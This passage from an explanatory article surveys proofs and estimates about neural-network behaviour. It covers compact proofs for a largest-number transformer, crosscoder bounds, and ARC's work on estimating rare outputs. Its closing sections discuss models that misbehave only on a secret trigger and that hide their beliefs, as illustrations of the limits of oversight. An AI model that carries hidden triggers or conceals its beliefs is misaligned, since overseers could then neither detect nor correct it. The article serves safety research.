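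Such a classifier could screen what users type before it reaches a chat model. A proof would cover every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and many points inside it correspond to no sentence. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the much larger model that converts sentences into numbers or the chat model that writes the answer.

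Another workaround is to use a second network to evaluate the output of the first. In the contest's image generators, the first network receives a distance and must draw a car that far ahead, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. It is hard to express "the car looks 20 metres away" as a formula about pixels, but easy to require an estimate between 19 and 21 metres. A tester could similarly attach a harm classifier to a chat model and try to prove that its score never exceeds a threshold. Such a proof would show that no prompt leads to an answer the classifier flags as harmful, but it would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier misses.

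An exhaustive test produces a list of the network's actual answers. People can often recognise a harmful answer without being able to define harm, so in principle they could find the harmful answers by reading the list. A proof over a region of inputs produces no such list, so harm has to be defined correctly before the proof begins.

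## Proofs and estimates from a network's internal workings

The verifiers in the previous section apply the same method to every network. A proof can be far shorter if it uses what one network has learned to do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's weights which algorithm the network runs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares proofs of this kind with exhaustive testing on the same networks.

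Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer, a single attention head, no ReLUs and about 8,300 weights. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so a tester can run them all. The researchers trained each network on less than 2.5 percent of them.

### How the network finds the largest number

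The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each number also has a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer. The network averages the four lists using the attention weights and picks the answer with the highest value.

In the trained networks, the score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by 1. The weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one lower. If the input is 5, 20, 18, 3, about 92 percent of the weight goes to 20 and almost all the rest to 18. The list for 20 favours 20 as the answer, so the network answers correctly. The lists for numbers below about 7 are less reliable, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small.

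This description does not prove what share of inputs the network gets right, so Gross and colleagues prove a minimum share using a theorem and a calculation on the network's weights. The theorem states that, for any network of this design, the calculation never gives a result above the network's true accuracy. They measure the length of a proof by the number of operations in the calculation.

### Reducing every sequence to three distinct numbers

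Suppose the input is 50, 12, 31, 20, and we want to know whether some wrong answer beats 50. Each number adds to the wrong answer's lead or subtracts from it. Attention divides all these effects by the same positive total, which cannot change the lead's sign. The outcome therefore depends on the sign of a sum with one term per number, g(50) + g(12) + g(31) + g(20).

The function g depends on the largest number, which determines the right answer, and on the final number, which affects the attention scores. We keep both fixed and vary the other two. The sum g(12) + g(31) cannot be larger than both 2g(12) and 2g(31). So if the network is right on 50, 12, 12, 20 and on 50, 31, 31, 20, it must also be right on 50, 12, 31, 20.

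Gross and colleagues call this step convexity. It reduces sequences of any length to "pure" ones with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the final one and one other, which may repeat. The proof must keep the largest number in place, because if it allowed all the attention to go to the worst number, its lower bound on accuracy would be zero.

The order of the numbers also has a small effect, so the proof assumes the worst order for each pure sequence. With v possible numbers and sequences of length K, this leaves at most v^3 × K cases instead of v^K. For sequences of four numbers, that is at most a million cases instead of 17 million. Most of the saving in operations comes from calculating the scores and lists once and then looking them up.

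| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2^47 | 0.9992 (exact) |
| Check the pure sequences | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Take worst cases separately, after shifting averages | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Take worst cases separately, without shifting averages | 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Shift averages and use the cheapest approximations | 2^21 | 0.283 |

Checking the pure sequences takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence. The shorter proofs find the worst case of each part of the calculation separately, so they don't have to go through every combination of three numbers. Like interval arithmetic, this can miss cancellations between parts. If one part equals y and another equals −y, moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums restores the cancellation. This step doubled the guaranteed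 accuracy with almost no extra computation.

Testing the network on a few thousand random sequences would give a closer estimate of its accuracy than the guarantee of 0.953, but it would not show which untested sequences the network gets right. The proof identifies groups of sequences and shows that the network is right on every sequence in them, apart from rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work. The proof therefore also gives a minimum accuracy for any other distribution of sequences.

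### From four numbers to fifty-two

Each extra number in a sequence multiplies the possible sequences by 64 but adds few pure sequences. Gross and colleagues applied the same proof to networks trained on longer sequences.

| Numbers in a sequence | Possible sequences | Operations to run them all | Operations for the proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 0.953 |
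| 5 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 0.914 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 0.884 |

Each proof took less than two minutes, whereas running every sequence of 20 numbers on the world's AI chips as of the end of 2025 would take about 3 × 10^14 years.

With 52 numbers there are 64^52, or 8 × 10^93, possible sequences, which is more than Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could test. There would be at most 14 million pure sequences, and the proof would take roughly 4 billion operations, which a laptop could do in a few seconds.

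Nobody has reported a guaranteed accuracy for 52 numbers. In the table, the guarantee falls by about three percentage points each time the length doubles. If that continued, the guarantee would be about 0.84 at 52 numbers. The proof would then cover about 7 × 10^93 sequences without running any of them through the whole network. It would leave out about 10^93 others, still too many to test, so it would be far from proving that the network never fails.

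### Small errors that compound

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the part of a network that nobody can explain. In the trained networks, one pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, accounts for nearly all of the attention scores. The next strongest pattern is about 600 times weaker. Replacing the finished table of scores with the main pattern therefore causes only a small error.

The table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this by simplifying each matrix separately. The error in each matrix was small, but they had no explanation of how the errors combine, so they had to assume the worst case. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy they could guarantee was trivial.

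A worst-case bound can be much larger than the typical error. If 1,000 errors of size 0.001 all have the same sign, they add up to 1. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.03, so the worst case is about 32 times larger. If this happened in each of ten layers and the factors multiplied, the final bound would be about 10^15 times too large.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, understanding a large network's main algorithm would not be enough to prove much about its behaviour.

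### Follow-up work

The proofs for the largest-number task required people to study the networks and write a theorem by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the approach in 2025 to networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as rotations. A more detailed explanation of those networks gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

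*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) itself tries to remove the handwork. A crosscoder is an extra network that rewrites the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a limited set of features. In principle, a single procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The proof tracks how far the crosscoder's version drifts from the real activity:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error,

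where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound reaches about 102 after ten layers.

The bound is still too loose to guarantee anything about a whole language model, though it gives a meaningful result for some single layers. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers penalised such overlaps when training crosscoders on a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30 to 60 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy in the rewriting. This makes the model easier to analyse but does not yet produce a useful proof about it.

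Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) combine interpretability with the region-based verifiers in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They look for circuits, small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. They run a copy of the circuit alongside the full network on the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a continuous region. In their experiments on small image networks, circuits found by sampling-based methods could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

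If the circuit's output is far enough from a failure, the full network's output must be safe too. But this does not avoid verifying the full network, because the proof that the two match requires it.

Finding the smallest circuit is also a search problem. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, three parts compute x2, x1 and x1, and the network combines their outputs with exclusive or, so the two copies of x1 cancel. Removing any single part changes the result, but the part that computes x2 gives the same result by itself. A search that removes one part at a time therefore stops with all three still in place, at what Bremermann would have called a point of stagnation.

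Zhang and colleagues prove claims about attention weights, and their method tightens bounds by using the fact that the weights add up to one. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. From these ranges alone, the first two could be equal. But the three lower limits already add up to one, so each weight must equal its lower limit, which makes the first exactly 0.5 and the second exactly 0.3.

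The two GPT-2 heads from the previous section both provably kept their main targets on only 1 of the 60 test sentences, while another pair did so on all 60. An explanation that holds for the sentences a researcher has looked at may therefore fail on inputs very close to them.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, which would give an estimate instead of a proof. Their project received funding from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimates to address failures that adversarial training misses.

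*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines a task called low-probability estimation. The aim is to estimate how often a model produces a precisely defined kind of output, over a given distribution of inputs, when that output is too rare to show up in a random sample. If 65,536 random tests produce no such output, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 22,000, but the true rate could be 10^−6 or 10^−20.

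Wu and Hilton tested four methods of estimating the probability of a rare event in transformers with one, two or four layers. The event was that a particular token became the model's top prediction. The inputs were eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal digits and English words in random order. To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 prompts, about 4.3 billion. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and allowed each method only 2^16, or 65,536, runs.

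Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a phrase that causes the event has a probability of 10^−8 in the original distribution and 10^−2 in the new one. About 655 of the 65,536 prompts will contain it. Each counts as a millionth of a case, so the estimate is again 10^−8.

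One version uses gradients to make helpful tokens more likely at each position independently. The other changes a prompt one token at a time, a procedure adapted from an attack on chat models. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which does not need an example of the rare event. The more successful one splits the activity in the model's last layer into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. Suppose the event requires an extreme value in both parts, and each extreme value has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each appears about 6.5 times, but the two almost certainly never appear together. Combining every observed first part with every observed second part gives 4.3 billion artificial cases, of which about 43 contain both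 extremes. This gives an estimate of 10^−8, which is correct if the parts are independent.

This method did worse than both importance sampling methods but better than the simplest extrapolation, which fits a bell curve and did barely better than giving the same best guess for every token. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's results using some of the true probabilities, which a tester would not have for an event too rare to measure.

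Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the event, a weakness that these experiments do not show. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible. But the outputs behave as if random, so anyone who knows what the model computes can estimate the probability of that output as 2^−256, or about 10^−77, without running the model.

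### Competing with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simpler example of how structure helps. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating each probability separately takes about 3 million runs in total, and multiplying the results gives 10^−18. Finding one catastrophic output by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs.

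In 2025, ARC turned this idea into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. According to the conjecture, every network has a short explanation of its structure that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. Sampling with N runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N, so the algorithm's expected squared error must be no larger than that. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. In one version of the conjecture, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of computation.

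The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces the average from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this, but illustrates it with a network that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a crude analysis suggests an average of 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because the network's structure gives no reason to expect 1 from the others.

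ARC expects such explanations to exist because a network's average output should not differ much from a naive estimate without a cause. If a circuit with 100 binary inputs outputs a 1 for 49 percent of its possible inputs, the difference from the expected 50 percent is far too large to be chance. One possible cause is that the circuit uses only 10 of its inputs. An algorithm given this fact can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those 10 inputs and get the exact average.

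Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak requirement for very rare events. If an event has probability p, sampling N inputs gives an expected squared error of about p/N, while always answering "zero" gives a squared error of p^2. For any event rarer than about 1 in N, "zero" is at least as accurate by this measure, though it is useless as a warning. ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

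### Networks with random weights

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC reports achieving this for wide networks with random weights. An MLP is a plain network of the kind described in the first section. The task is to estimate the network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

One can calculate the average output of the previous section's function, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), without running the network. If x follows a standard normal distribution, each ReLU has an average output of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, so f has an average of 0.798. The average over a random sample of 10,000 inputs would typically differ from this value by about 0.006.

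In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is again close to normal and the calculation can continue layer by layer. ARC's algorithm also tracks departures from a normal distribution, using statistics called cumulants. The simplest are the mean, variance and covariance, and higher ones describe how three or more neurons vary together. Tracking more of them gives a more accurate estimate but takes more computation.

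For a network with n neurons per layer, the algorithm is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy, if n is large enough for the network's depth. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. It also sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in N to within 30 percent, using about as many operations as N random tests.

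The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised it for real hardware. A more serious limitation is that it relies on the weights being random. Training can create complicated relationships among many neurons, which the algorithm would miss. ARC thinks that building up an explanation during training could reveal these relationships, but has not yet shown how.

### A trained network with 432 weights

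ARC struggles with trained networks even when they are tiny. Its *AlgZoo* contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied most are trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest of these has 10 weights and takes two numbers, x0 and x1, so it only has to find the smaller one. In each of several regions, its output depends on the sign of a weighted difference, a0x0 − a1x1. In two of the regions, the answer is right everywhere only if a0 and a1 are equal. They differ by about 1 part in 2^11, which slightly tilts the line where the network's answer changes. The inputs between this line and the correct one make up about 1/(2π × 2^11) of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

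A network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. On this network, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions.

The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. It has too many regions to check one by one, so ARC looked for neurons whose function it could identify. Two neurons together track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number so far leaving out one recent number. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest. The new maximum is then the second-largest number.

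ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But ARC has explained only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the others have dense connections, and the small errors in the explanation add up. ARC has no mechanistic estimate for the trained network that matches sampling, and says finding one would be a major breakthrough.

All the proofs and estimates in this section concern toy transformers, random networks or small trained models, not frontier systems. A chat model with a trillion weights is more than two billion times larger than the network that ARC cannot yet match.

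### Whether good estimates are possible

A former ARC researcher doubts that the approach can ever work for chat models. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay on ARC's plans, uses the example of estimating how likely ChatGPT is to write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you" when the prompt is ten random words from a dictionary. The author considers a reliable estimate "clearly impossible" because a reply could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways. If the model can search the web, the estimate also depends on what it finds there.

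The essay also points out that some of the necessary facts are not in the network. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10^−12. If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10^−4, which is 25 million times higher. The correct probability depends on what people write, and the model's weights may not contain that information.

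According to the essay, ARC usually replies that its estimates only have to be as good as what the model itself "knows". For example, a model waiting for a signal to misbehave must have some expectation of how likely the signal is. The author worked at ARC for a year and still could not explain what "knows" means here. The author also suspects that extracting a belief from a model that is trying to hide it is a separate problem, which estimates over a distribution of inputs would not solve.

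The essay counts only two results on the subject, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method and a theorem about a toy case. It omits ARC's results on random networks, which show that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling on some rare events. ARC's results do not answer the objection about chat models, because nobody has extended the method to trained networks of realistic size.

Even an accurate estimate of the probability of failure may be too small to serve as a warning. For the model that misbehaves only when it sees one of two secret 1,024-bit primes, that probability is about 10^−308 if the test prompts contain random numbers of that length. Training the model to reduce it further would probably not change what the model does when someone enters one of the primes. According to the essay, ARC acknowledges this problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but nobody has yet proposed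 one.
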